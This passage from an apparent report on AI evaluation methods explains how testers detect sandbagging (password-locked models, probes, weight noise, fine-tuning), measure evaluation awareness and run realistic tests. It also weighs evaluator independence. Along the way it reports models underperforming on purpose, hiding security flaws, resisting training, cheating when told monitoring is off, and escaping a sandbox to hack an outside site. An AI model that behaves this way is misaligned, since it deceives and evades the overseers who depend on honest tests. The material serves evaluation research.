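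Reasoning records that show no sign of sandbagging are weaker evidence. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a commentary on LessWrong, describes Anthropic as believing that a sandbagging model might not always reveal its plan in writing, but probably would at least once. The arithmetic partly supports this. If a model mentions its plan in only 2% of the runs in which it sandbags, the chance that it never mentions it in 300 such runs is 0.98^300, or about 0.2%.

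But that calculation assumes that each run is an independent chance for the model to reveal in writing that it is underperforming on purpose. A model that has learned never to write this down, or that can underperform without reasoning it through, will reveal nothing in any of the 300 runs. The commentary objects that nobody should count on a model to keep writing out its plans.

### Looking for suspicious mistakes

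On a multiple-choice test with four options, someone who knows nothing gets about 25% right by guessing. On 100 questions, guessing produces 14 or fewer correct answers less than 1% of the time, so someone who scores that low probably knew many of the answers and avoided them. Neuropsychologists have used this principle for decades to check whether patients are exaggerating their difficulties, as *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains.

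The same work tested this on small language models instructed to fail. Their choices depended on an option's position in the list, and they mostly didn't avoid the correct answers. On four-option questions with the correct answers spread evenly across positions, a model that always picks the third option will score about 25% and appear not to know the answers.

*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) followed up by shuffling the options. If a model keeps picking the same position wherever the correct answer moves, it isn't responding much to the content. Shuffling might catch a crude sandbagger, but a more capable one could imitate both the accuracy and the answer pattern of a weaker model. Taylor and colleagues had already trained a model to do almost exactly that.

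### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, who work at AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, set up a contest between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose. The blue team had to work out which models were underperforming, and on which tests, without knowing how many were doing so or how the red team had made them.

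The two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. The red team locked them with passwords, as Greenblatt and colleagues had done with theirs. Without the password, the models imitated the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Cedar's password was a string of rarely used tokens at the very start of the prompt. Oak's was a two-space indentation in the description of its tools. Oak did well on hacking tasks with that indentation and badly with the usual four spaces.

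The other three models weren't sandbagging, but the red team gave them features that might look suspicious. The blue team could compare every model with an ordinary copy of Llama 3.1 8B. To win, it had to assign at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to each model that was sandbagging and no more than 50% to each one that wasn't, and give understandable evidence for its accusations.

In phase one, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could do anything except train the models. In phase two, it had another 80 hours and could also train them. The table shows the team's estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

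| Model | What it was | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent, but sometimes switched language while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent: Llama 3.1 8B, padded to look like a larger model | 95% | 95% |

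The blue team classified one model correctly in phase one and two in phase two. If it had said that no model was sandbagging, it would have got three right but missed both sandbaggers. After phase one, it wrote that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed. The scoring rules probably encouraged the team to exaggerate its probabilities, but that doesn't explain why it trusted Cedar.

Most of the false accusations in phase one came from reading transcripts and trying different prompts. An AI reviewer noticed that Baobab had scored 49.9% on a set of science questions and suggested it had aimed for almost exactly half to avoid suspicion. Team members suspected Yew because it kept repeating commands that had already failed, but Yew was just a weak model. They had expected it to be better than the reference model, but it was the same model with padding added.

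The team also tried sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses, on the theory that only a sandbagging model would improve much. Models that weren't sandbagging often improved as much as those that were, or more. The method produced one good lead, an eight-point gain for Oak on the hacking tasks, but the team had no principled way to distinguish it from the false leads.

The blue team did much better in an earlier practice game. It caught one of two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused no innocent models. The models in that game were simpler, and the innocent ones had no misleading habits. At least one of the sandbaggers was trained on examples from a model told to fail, and it sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes. Cedar was trained to match a real weaker model's next-word probabilities, so its mistakes looked natural. A detection method that works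 on models told to fail may therefore be much less effective against a careful sandbagger.

### Probes and noise

A probe is a simple classifier that testers train on a model's internal activity. The blue team trained its probes to distinguish a model's activity when it was told to play an honest character from its activity when it was told to play a dishonest one. If the difference carries over to real tests, a probe can detect signs of deception even when the model's answers look normal.

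The probes gave consistently high readings for Cedar across many tests, which made them the best evidence available in phase one. But the team didn't trust them enough to act on them, and it had some reason for doubt, since double negatives set off the probes on Baobab. Maple also looked suspicious because the team had compared its readings with a small, unrepresentative set of ordinary conversations. It no longer looked suspicious when the researchers later used a larger set.

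Oak's probe didn't work at all. The team found this out when they told Oak to do badly and the probe's readings didn't rise. This check takes little effort and is worth doing for any probe, but it can't solve a more basic problem. Testers need some examples where they know the model is behaving honestly. If the model is also deceptive in those, its readings elsewhere won't stand out.

Testers can also add small random changes, or noise, to a model's weights. Noise usually lowers the score of a model that is not sandbagging. If the model is sandbagging, the noise may raise its score by damaging whatever is holding its performance down. Tice and colleagues reported in 2024 that this sometimes worked.

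Taylor and colleagues tried the method after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. Noise multiplied a model's best score by 1.09 on average where it was sandbagging and by 1.04 where it was performing normally. A model that starts at 50% would rise to about 55% in the first case and 52% in the second. In earlier tests, noise had roughly doubled the scores of models given simple instructions to fail, so this is another method that looks much better on easy cases. It also requires many repeated runs, which takes a lot of compute for long tasks.

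### Training the model to do its best

The most successful method was fine-tuning a suspect model on one correct worked example from the test itself. The blue team trained the suspect repeatedly on a single transcript of a stronger model solving a task, but didn't have time to do this with Yew. Cedar improved greatly on the tests where it had been sandbagging, which raised the estimated probability that it was a sandbagger from 25% to 96%.

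The team missed Oak because it ran out of time before training Oak on a hacking example. It had tried examples from other kinds of test, seen no improvement on the hacking tasks and lowered its estimate to 49%. When the researchers later trained Oak on a hacking example, its hacking score rose by about 35 points. Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, had improved on hacking even after training on a science question. So training on one subject can expose a model that holds back everywhere, but it may miss one that holds back on a single subject. Training the models to stop refusing exposed neither.

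A rise in the score doesn't prove sandbagging. One example raised Baobab's science score by 10 points, and the ordinary reference model gained 10 points on a reasoning test. The blue team also kept the best-scoring version from many rounds of training, which probably inflated every gain somewhat. Even when a model is sandbagging, the gain can be a misleading measure of how much it underperformed. Oak improved by only 13 points with its password, far less than with training.

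Taylor and colleagues therefore advise developers to focus on removing sandbagging, by training the model on examples of the test tasks, before they measure dangerous capabilities. Suppose a model scores 42% on a hacking test with a threshold of 50%, then scores 61% after training on one example. The developer should treat the model as above the threshold, whether it had been sandbagging or the testers had failed to get its best work. If attackers can't train the model, the developer might argue that the training taught the model something new, but the developer should have evidence for that.

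This advice also fits the EU's Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI, which requires elicitation methods that minimise the risk of sandbagging (Apollo Research, 2026). The Code doesn't require anyone to prove that a particular model sandbagged. Detection is still useful, because a developer that only removes sandbagging may never learn that its model was trying to deceive it.

Training can also fail to reveal deliberate underperformance. Training on examples requires correct ones, which may not exist for open-ended research. Reinforcement learning can work without them if testers can recognise good answers, but there is nothing to reward if the model never gives one. A scheming model might also perform well during training and underperform again afterwards. Cedar and Oak had learned to underperform automatically rather than strategically, so they better represent a model whose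 developer wants to fool evaluators than one that has its own reasons to underperform.

### Models that resist training

Later work has made some of these methods look less dependable. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) studies a model that checks code for security flaws and reports only some of those it finds. The model is sandbagging on safety work rather than on a capability test, but getting it to reveal what it knows is a similar problem.

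In one experiment, researchers collected 500 pieces of code with known flaws. Half had flaws that a small model could usually find. The other half had flaws that the small model nearly always missed but a larger model usually found. The researchers then trained the larger model to report the easy flaws and hide the hard ones. Someone relying on the small model to check the larger model's work would see nothing wrong.

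The researchers trained the model in three stages. First, they trained it on answers it had given when instructed to sandbag. Next, they trained it to keep hiding what it knew when another model questioned it over several rounds. Finally, they trained it to resist further training. Earlier models trained to sandbag had often revealed what they were hiding after a little training on unrelated material, even ordinary answers written in pirate English. The new model resisted questioning and unrelated training much better. This included training on pirate English, which the researchers had left out of its preparation. They rate its overall resistance to training as only partial.

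This doesn't overturn the result with Cedar and Oak, because the blue team in that game had correct examples from a stronger model. Finke and colleagues assumed an overseer who couldn't solve the hard cases and had only the small model's answers to train on. Many capability tests have known solutions, so testers can still write correct examples, but the new model is more worrying for work that nobody can check.

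A real overseer might also be able to catch the model by reading its written reasoning, where it often identified the hidden flaw correctly. Finke and colleagues kept this reasoning from the overseer in the experiment so that they could tell a model that was hiding an answer from one that had lost the ability to find it.

### What a clean review can rule out

Anthropic has checked for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by having one model grade another's test transcripts. In the company's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded each of 1,000 transcripts from 0 to 10 for signs such as refusals and deliberate inaccuracy, according to an online summary titled *Sandbagging*.

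Suppose a review of this size finds no sandbagging at all. If the reviewer would have caught every case, the 95% upper bound on the share of runs with sandbagging is about 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3%. If the reviewer misses some cases, the bound rises:

upper bound = 0.3% ÷ share of cases the reviewer catches

| Share of cases caught | 95% upper bound on sandbagging |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 0.6% |
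| 20% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 0% | No bound |

The case in the bottom row is realistic. The blue team in the auditing game found no suspicious behaviour in Cedar's transcripts, so 1,000 clean transcripts from a model like Cedar would be almost no evidence that it hadn't underperformed on purpose.

A team can estimate the share of sandbagging transcripts that a reviewer catches by mixing in transcripts from models known to be sandbagging. If the reviewer catches 10 out of 50, the estimate is 20%, but the true share could be as low as 11%, which raises the bound to nearly 3%. The estimate will be too optimistic unless the known cases include careful imitators as well as models told to fail.

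The 1,000 transcripts in Anthropic's review also came from two versions of the model. The final version produced 403 on non-biological tasks, and a helpful-only version produced 597 on biological tasks. If the two versions might behave differently, the team should calculate separate bounds for each. If the reviewer catches one case in five and flags no transcripts, the upper bounds are 3.7% for the final version and 2.5% for the helpful-only version.

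Even a low rate of sandbagging could matter if the cases are concentrated. At 1.5%, 15 of the 1,000 runs would be sandbagged, which could lower the overall success rate by at most 1.5 percentage points. But if all 15 were among the 50 runs used to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, they could lower the success rate on those runs by 30 points. It makes sense to review every run in the most important tests and a sample of the rest.

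### Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong commentary on the report, quotes its definition of covert capabilities as the ability to "intentionally undermine the various oversight mechanisms" that Anthropic relies on. A model could lack that ability in general and still hide a dangerous skill by doing badly on purpose in a particular biology test.

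The commentary calls this the report's most important claim because many of the others depend on it. Anthropic hasn't seen severe misalignment in its models, and if the models are bad at hiding it, that absence of evidence is a good sign.

The more likely Anthropic would be to notice signs of misalignment, the more reassuring it is to find none. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is seriously misaligned. If a misaligned model would leave visible traces 95% of the time and Anthropic finds none, that estimate should fall to about 0.6%. If it would leave traces only half the time, the estimate should fall to about 5%.

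Outside testing gives some support to a similar claim about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, AISI found that the model could not yet reliably sustain subtle hidden reasoning without being caught. But a stealth test is itself a capability test, so a model could sandbag on it. The developer would then be relying on a low stealth score to show that the model's low scores are genuine. The developer can partly avoid this circular reasoning by training the model to do its best on the stealth test too.

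Anthropic concedes that sandbagging is hard to detect. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, it also argues that sandbagging is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself and that staff might still catch it. These arguments are more plausible for a model that puts too little effort into safety research, where other people may notice poor work, than for one that hides its ability to help with a weapon.

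## Checking whether the model behaves the same when it is not being tested

A model that does its best on every capability test may still behave better in tests than it does with real users. Alignment evaluations are the most exposed to this problem because they measure what a model chooses to do. A model that recognises a blackmail test can pass it by not blackmailing anyone, but recognising a hacking test won't help it solve tasks beyond its ability.

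Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. To judge whether it has spoiled a result, testers need to find out whether the model can tell tests from real use, whether it says when it is being tested, and whether its behaviour changes. They can't infer one answer from another. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that the ability to recognise a test and the ability to act on that recognition vary independently.

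### Whether the model can tell

The usual way to check whether a model can tell tests from real use is to show it transcripts of both and ask which are which. Needham and colleagues did this with 1,000 transcripts in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

The AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC) is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. A model that gives every transcript a high suspicion score can still have a high AUC, as long as it usually scores test transcripts higher than real ones.

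*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on a new set of 746 transcripts. After each transcript, the models answered up to five questions about whether it came from a test, and the share of "test" answers was the suspicion score. The AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the newest model tested did better than the company's older ones, so models released since then can probably do better still.

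Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on one set of transcripts and 0.76 on the other, so these figures depend heavily on the material. In the newer set, 76% of the test transcripts were chats, compared with 56% of the real ones. A model that called every chat a test and everything else real would get an AUC of about 0.60. Writing style also affects the results. All the models that Li and colleagues checked for this rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. If the test transcripts come from one company's model and the real ones from another's, the AUC partly measures the difference in style.

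Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on awareness, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. This assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested.

A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look better than it is, but if it fails to recognise some tests, testing can still reveal the problem. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it believes are real and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises 80% of tests and wrongly suspects a test in 20% of real conversations, it will misbehave in 2% of test runs and 8% of real conversations. The test understates the rate of misbehaviour by a factor of four, but 300 runs would still produce about six cases.

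A model is much harder to catch if it misbehaves only when it assigns a probability near 100% to the situation being real. Suppose it assigns that probability in 1% of tests and 20% of real conversations, and misbehaves in 10% of those cases. Its misbehavior rate is then 0.1% in tests and 2% in real use, and there is a 74% chance that 300 test runs will show no misbehavior.

### Whether it says so

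Testers can also search a model's reasoning and answers for remarks about being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found such remarks in 36.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs when the model could reason before answering and 26.5% when it couldn't. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 17.1% and 12.7%.

A model may mention tests less often while recognising more of them, so a fall in this rate can be misleading. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports AISI's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80% of the time but mentioned them in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and mentioned them in 11% of interactions.

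The rate also depends on the scenarios. Apollo Research saw so many of these remarks in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it declined to give an alignment assessment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) uses this episode to show why the problem matters.

A simple word search will miss some of the remarks a model makes about being tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 OpenAI post, reports that o3 came to use words like "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be checking its work. The researchers needed extensive manual review to notice this. During training that was meant to improve o3's abilities and included no alignment tests, the share of alignment-test runs in which it said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

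Researchers look for unspoken test awareness by examining a model's internal activity. Heidari and colleagues trained probes on six open models and found that the probes could distinguish test prompts from real ones in every model, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. But a probe's score for a prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, about what a random direction in the model's activity would give. Models may often notice tests without saying so, or the probes, which the researchers built from only 16 pairs of sentences, may have been detecting something other than test awareness.

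Anthropic used an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the oracle's descriptions indicated very high rates of unspoken awareness of being tested in a blackmail scenario. The company examined 50 tokens from each run and counted the model as aware if the description of any token mentioned a test, so one wrong description was enough to flag a run by mistake. If the oracle wrongly mentioned a test for 2% of tokens, and the errors were independent, it would flag 64% of runs in which the model did not suspect a test.

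### Whether its behaviour changes

To find out whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour, researchers have to add or remove that suspicion while keeping the scenario the same. Comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't isn't enough, because a strange scenario may cause both suspicion and bad behaviour.

Studies that change or isolate a model's written remarks about being tested have produced conflicting results on whether those remarks affect its behaviour. Apollo and OpenAI (2025) found that o3's remarks influenced how often it misbehaved. But *A Calibrated Instrument* also cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that such remarks have little effect on the behaviour of reasoning models.

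Anthropic tried to suppress Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested. It recorded the model's internal activity for pairs of sentences, such as one describing an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" and one describing an AI having a conversation. It then subtracted a small multiple of the difference between the two recordings from the model's activity during a range of tests. As a control, it did the same with unrelated pairs, such as sentences about a train arriving and leaving. The pair about an AI in conversation had the strongest effects.

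| Test | Effect of suppressing awareness |
|---|---|
| Audits: helping users with misuse, following harmful instructions from an operator | Moderate rise in bad behaviour |
| Audits: seeking power, deceiving users unprompted | Smaller rise |
| Blackmail, framing someone for a crime, sabotaging research | Stayed near zero |
| Helping to mislead a user, flattery | Stayed near zero |
| Biology questions | No significant change in score |

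With its awareness of being tested suppressed, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more in the audits than Opus 4.5 normally did, but less than Sonnet 4.5. The ordinary audit results therefore probably make Opus 4.6 look somewhat safer against misuse than it is. Anthropic suggests that considering whether it is being tested may instead be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with a real criminal.

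The near-zero blackmail results are weaker evidence than they seem, because steering almost eliminated the model's remarks about being tested but the oracle still detected fairly high rates of unspoken awareness. If those readings are right, Anthropic mostly measured how the model behaves when it still suspects a test but doesn't mention it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for the model and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply. Anthropic again reported concerning hints of awareness in the later Claude Opus 4.8, with only modest effects on behaviour.

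Steering can also change behaviour directly, without changing whether the model thinks it is being tested. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that were unusually active or inactive when a model wrote about being tested. The rate of such remarks was between 12.6% and 51.8%, depending on the model and benchmark, and fell to at most 1.4% when they held 5,000 of these neurons at their normal level. Holding random neurons steady had little effect.

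In the open model QwQ-32B, this also made the model refuse fewer harmful requests, even in runs where it hadn't mentioned a test. The loss of the written remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals. Many of the neurons also pushed the model towards refusing. When the researchers left that part of the neurons' output alone, about half of the lost refusals returned, while the remarks stayed suppressed.

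Suppose steering lowers a model's refusal rate from 90% to 70%. If half of that drop came from weakening refusal directly, as in QwQ-32B, 80% would be a better estimate than 70% of the refusal rate real users would see. Nobody knows whether the same split holds for other models, so the developer should report both the steered and unsteered rates and treat the difference as a warning rather than use it to correct the unsteered rate.

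### Models that misbehave when they suspect a test

Some models behave worse when they suspect a test, though the discussion so far has assumed the opposite. Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Propensities Please*, put 13 open models in obvious tests where misbehaving would let them avoid a threat such as a shutdown. They looked for models that behaved well because they were being watched and found none. The models mostly either declined to misbehave because it would be dishonest, or misbehaved while knowing they were in a test. OpenAI likewise found high rates of misbehaviour in several of its alignment tests even though o3 was reasoning more and more about how those tests might be graded.

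A model that suspects a test might misbehave because it reasons that nothing in a simulation has consequences. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that it may instead be trying to please safety researchers by giving them the interesting result they seem to want. Even when told they were talking to real users, models classified 15% to 55% of the conversations as tests. Prompts written in the style of an AI researcher, with technical vocabulary and citations, raised the rate by 13 to 27 percentage points. Baek and colleagues argue that a model hiding bad intentions should behave well if it suspects a test despite being told the users are real, yet models misbehave in experiments of this kind.

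The argument has a gap, because a model that suspects a test in 15% to 55% of cases could be misbehaving in the cases where it doesn't. Baek and colleagues also concede that a scheming model might not always act on its suspicions. They examined the internal activity of one small model but couldn't separate the two explanations.

This matters because testers may be tempted to correct their results by throwing out every run in which the model mentions a test. The table shows two invented models that each mention a test in 400 of 1,000 runs.

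| | Misbehaviour when it mentions a test | Misbehaviour when it doesn't | All runs | After dropping runs that mention a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Q | 2% | 8% | 5.6% | 8% |
| Model R | 12% | 4% | 7.2% | 4% |

The correction makes Model Q's result more worrying and Model R's more reassuring, but neither corrected figure is safe to use as it stands. If Model R mentions a test mainly in the most tempting scenarios, the testers have thrown out their hardest cases. They should at least compare runs of the same scenario in which the model does and doesn't mention a test.

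Dropping the runs in which the model mentions being tested also leaves in the runs where it noticed but didn't say so. If Opus 4.6 noticed 80% of AISI's tests while working on them and mentioned only 2.3%, it would still be aware of the test in about 80% of the remaining runs. Multiplying the measured rate by a standard factor wouldn't work either, because the rate is too high for some models and too low for others.

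### More realistic scenarios

The most obvious remedy is to make the test look like real use. In AISI's case study, Souly and colleagues did this for a scenario in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. They started with Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model plays the user and simulates the results of the tested model's actions. Petri's simulations were often unconvincing, with suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results, so the team copied the tools and instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by inspecting the requests it sends.

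To check the result, they took tasks from AISI's own use of Claude Code and ran them through the simulation. They then showed models a real transcript and a simulated one and asked which came from a test. The best model got 62% right, and most did worse than chance. That is a good result for the simulation, although a model that reliably picks the wrong transcript must still be detecting some difference.

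Even with the same simulated tools, all the models found the sabotage scenarios more test-like than real transcripts. More realistic tools can't fully disguise a task that a model would rarely meet in real work. Souly and colleagues argue that this may do little harm, because a model would be just as suspicious if the same task came up for real. But a model that has worked in a company for months may have plenty of evidence that the task is real, and a short simulation can't supply that evidence.

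The four models produced no confirmed sabotage. But Souly and colleagues point out that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident it won't be caught, or might wait for some other trigger, and their scenarios could miss both. The method also carries a subtler risk, because the model running the simulation can rewind the conversation and try again when the tested model voices suspicion. Souly and colleagues expect this to have a minor effect at present, but repeated retries may select for conversations in which the tested model is suspicious and doesn't say so.

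Anthropic ran into an obstacle when someone asked Opus 4.6 to write code that would disguise test prompts as real ones. The model refused on the grounds that this would undermine safety evaluations.

### Replaying real traffic

Testers can reuse real requests instead of inventing scenarios. The requests themselves can't look artificial, since people made them while working. Anthropic reran 9,000 randomly chosen requests that its staff had made to Claude Code, this time with Opus 4.6, and flagged no sabotage.

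The calculation used for sandbagging reviews gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.03% on the sabotage rate if the reviewer catches every case. If the reviewer catches only one in five, the bound is 0.17%, or up to 170 acts of sabotage in 100,000 requests. The bound applies only to requests like those replayed. If staff had never given the model a chance to alter the training of its successor, for example, the replay can't show what the model would do if it had one.

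A replayed conversation can also contain clues that it is a test. In a method that Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2025, testers take a real conversation, remove the last reply, and have the new model write its own. The earlier replies still come from a different model. Li and colleagues tried regenerating up to nine of the final messages, but the differences in style between model families remained however many they regenerated. They recommend using traffic from the same family as the model under test. For agents, testers also have to reconstruct the files and systems the original model was working with, and any mistake is a clue that the model is being tested.

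Real traffic is useful for comparison even without a replay. OpenAI searched samples of ordinary use for reasoning about graders and oversight, and confirmed it in about 0.01% of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT replies. If mentions of being graded appear in a fifth of a model's test runs but almost never in its conversations with users, the tests differ from real use in some way the model can detect.

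### Training the model to believe that nobody is watching

Haroen and colleagues instead accept that the model will recognise the test, and try to change its belief about whether anyone will see the result. Telling the model that monitoring is off doesn't work well, because it may treat the message as part of the test. They therefore trained models on invented documents that present the message as trustworthy, for example by explaining that a company's monitoring often fails while the company changes software suppliers.

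In one test, the model played a sales assistant that could hide a subscription's unfavourable cancellation terms from a customer. In another, it could cheat on coding tasks. The researchers had instructed Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.1 to pursue a hidden goal only when nobody was watching, whereas the GPT OSS model had learned to chase rewards in earlier training. The table shows how often each model misbehaved before and after training on the documents.

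| Model and test | Told monitoring was on | Told monitoring was off |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, sales | 3% → 14% | 11% → 90% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, coding | 0% → 0% | 16% → 58% |
| GPT OSS 120B, sales | under 1% → under 1% | 9% → 33% |

The useful measure is the gap between the two conditions. For Kimi, it grew from 8 points before training to 76 afterwards. Across the experiments the researchers highlight, the gap widened by 24 to 68 points.

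The training might create the bad behaviour it is meant to reveal. To test this, the researchers applied the same training to the ordinary version of GPT OSS, which had no such tendency, and the gap didn't widen. Training the reward-chasing version on unrelated documents had no significant effect either. They conclude that changed tendencies explain at most a minority of the effect, though they can't fully rule them out. In one set of coding tasks, misbehaviour also rose from 3% to 32% when the model was told that monitoring was on, so the training doesn't always work as intended. It also often damaged the models' reasoning, which the researchers had to repair with a further training step.

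A wider gap is good evidence of a hidden tendency. An unchanged gap proves little, because the documents may not have changed the model's beliefs, or the scenario may not have given it an incentive to act on the tendency. The method is untested on a model that hides its behaviour on its own, because the researchers couldn't find one. Its practical advantage over steering is that testers don't have to understand the model's internal activity, though they do need permission to fine-tune it.

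### Written reasoning as evidence

Much of the evidence about test awareness comes from what models write while they work, and it is becoming less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. The monitor is typically another AI model that reviews an agent's actions and the reasoning text the agent uses to plan them (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). That text can become less revealing from one model to the next. When Anthropic told models to carry out a harmful side task without making a monitor suspicious, Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26% of the time.

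Test results are already hard to interpret, as one from OpenAI shows. In a test where o3 could falsify a log, an early version reasoned about graders or oversight in 54.9% of runs and misbehaved in 95.2%. In the released version, after alignment training, the figures were 2.7% and 0.7%. OpenAI said it couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned to stop writing about the grader while still acting on what it expected the grader to reward.

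If a model's written reasoning stops mentioning graders or tests, a developer should claim an improvement only when other evidence supports it, such as steering that leaves the model's behaviour unchanged or a low rate of misbehaviour in replayed traffic.

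## Choosing who runs the tests and what access they get

Many of the checks described so far depend on things that only the developer has, such as the training data, a version of the model without refusals, and records of how people use the model. But the developer also has the most to gain from a reassuring result. An outside evaluator has less at stake, but usually has to work with whatever the developer agrees to share.

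### Developers, outside evaluators and governments

A developer can test a model for months, starting long before it is finished. Its engineers know how they trained the model and can quickly fix a faulty test harness. They can also study material that outsiders almost never see, as Anthropic did when it replayed thousands of requests from its own staff.

Some dangers arise so early in a model's development that outsiders may never get a chance to test for them. In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal testing broke out of their sandbox (an isolated test environment), evaded the company's monitoring, and hacked Hugging Face. Apollo Research argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught this.

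A company that tests its own model has a financial stake in the result, and this can influence which scores even honest employees question.

OpenAI argues in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside evaluators can validate safety claims and protect against blind spots. Their main problem is a lack of time. Apollo and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Outside groups also struggle to find enough experts. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who thinks an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team.

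Government testers can draw on secret intelligence about real attackers, and they don't need the developer's money. But their role depends on politics. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported in September that the White House preferred to let the industry police itself. According to CSO Online (2026), OpenAI had proposed in June that the federal government test the most capable models before release, but without the power to block a release.

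| | Developer | Outside evaluator | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | Best | Depends on what the developer shares | Same, but may know more about attackers |
| Access | Everything | Set by contract | Set by agreement or law |
| Incentives | Wants to release the model | Wants to be invited back | Follows political priorities |
| Security | Shares no secrets | More people know the secrets | Same, but may have secure facilities |
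| Time | Months | Often days or weeks | Often days or weeks |
| Freedom to publish | Complete, but has little reason to publish bad news | Limited by contract | May withhold results for security or political reasons |

Companies often give security as a reason to limit outside access. The concern has some basis, since OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had gone beyond their intended boundaries during tests at two outside partners. But the same problem has occurred in developers' own tests. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, list three incidents in which Anthropic's tests let models reach the internet and get into other organisations' systems. Outside testers could also leak trade secrets, but so could employees who leave for a competitor.

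A sensible way to divide the work is for the developer to run the full set of tests, and for outsiders to repeat the few that the release decision depends on and add some that the developer hasn't seen.

### Four questions about independence

Almost any evaluator that the developer doesn't own can call itself independent. Readers learn more by asking who pays the evaluator, who picks the tests, who can edit or veto the report, and what happens after bad results.

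A developer may pay an evaluator not only in fees but also by providing computing, equipment and office space, or by buying the evaluator's other products. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors disclose all financial relationships. It also recommends standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

They think auditors should be able to set their own measures and criteria, because an evaluator who only checks the company's chosen tests will miss whatever the company left out. The interpretability company Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four outside assessors, is among the less independent evaluators. Its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. That may be very useful to OpenAI, but it gives the public little assurance.

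A developer's veto over publication can mislead readers even if every published report is accurate. Suppose evaluators complete 100 assessments and find a serious problem in 20. If developers block 15 of those 20 reports, the public sees 85 reports, of which only 5 (about 6%) describe a serious problem. If evaluators may announce each veto, readers at least know that 15 reports are missing.

If the results are unfavorable, a developer might stop inviting the evaluator back, sue it, or quietly withdraw from the project. The evaluator may worry about these possibilities even if its contract doesn't mention them.

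### METR under two sets of terms

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI provided the final model, a version without the usual guardrails, and the model's raw chain of thought. It also answered a questionnaire about key safety claims. In return, METR had to get its write-up approved by OpenAI's communications and legal teams.

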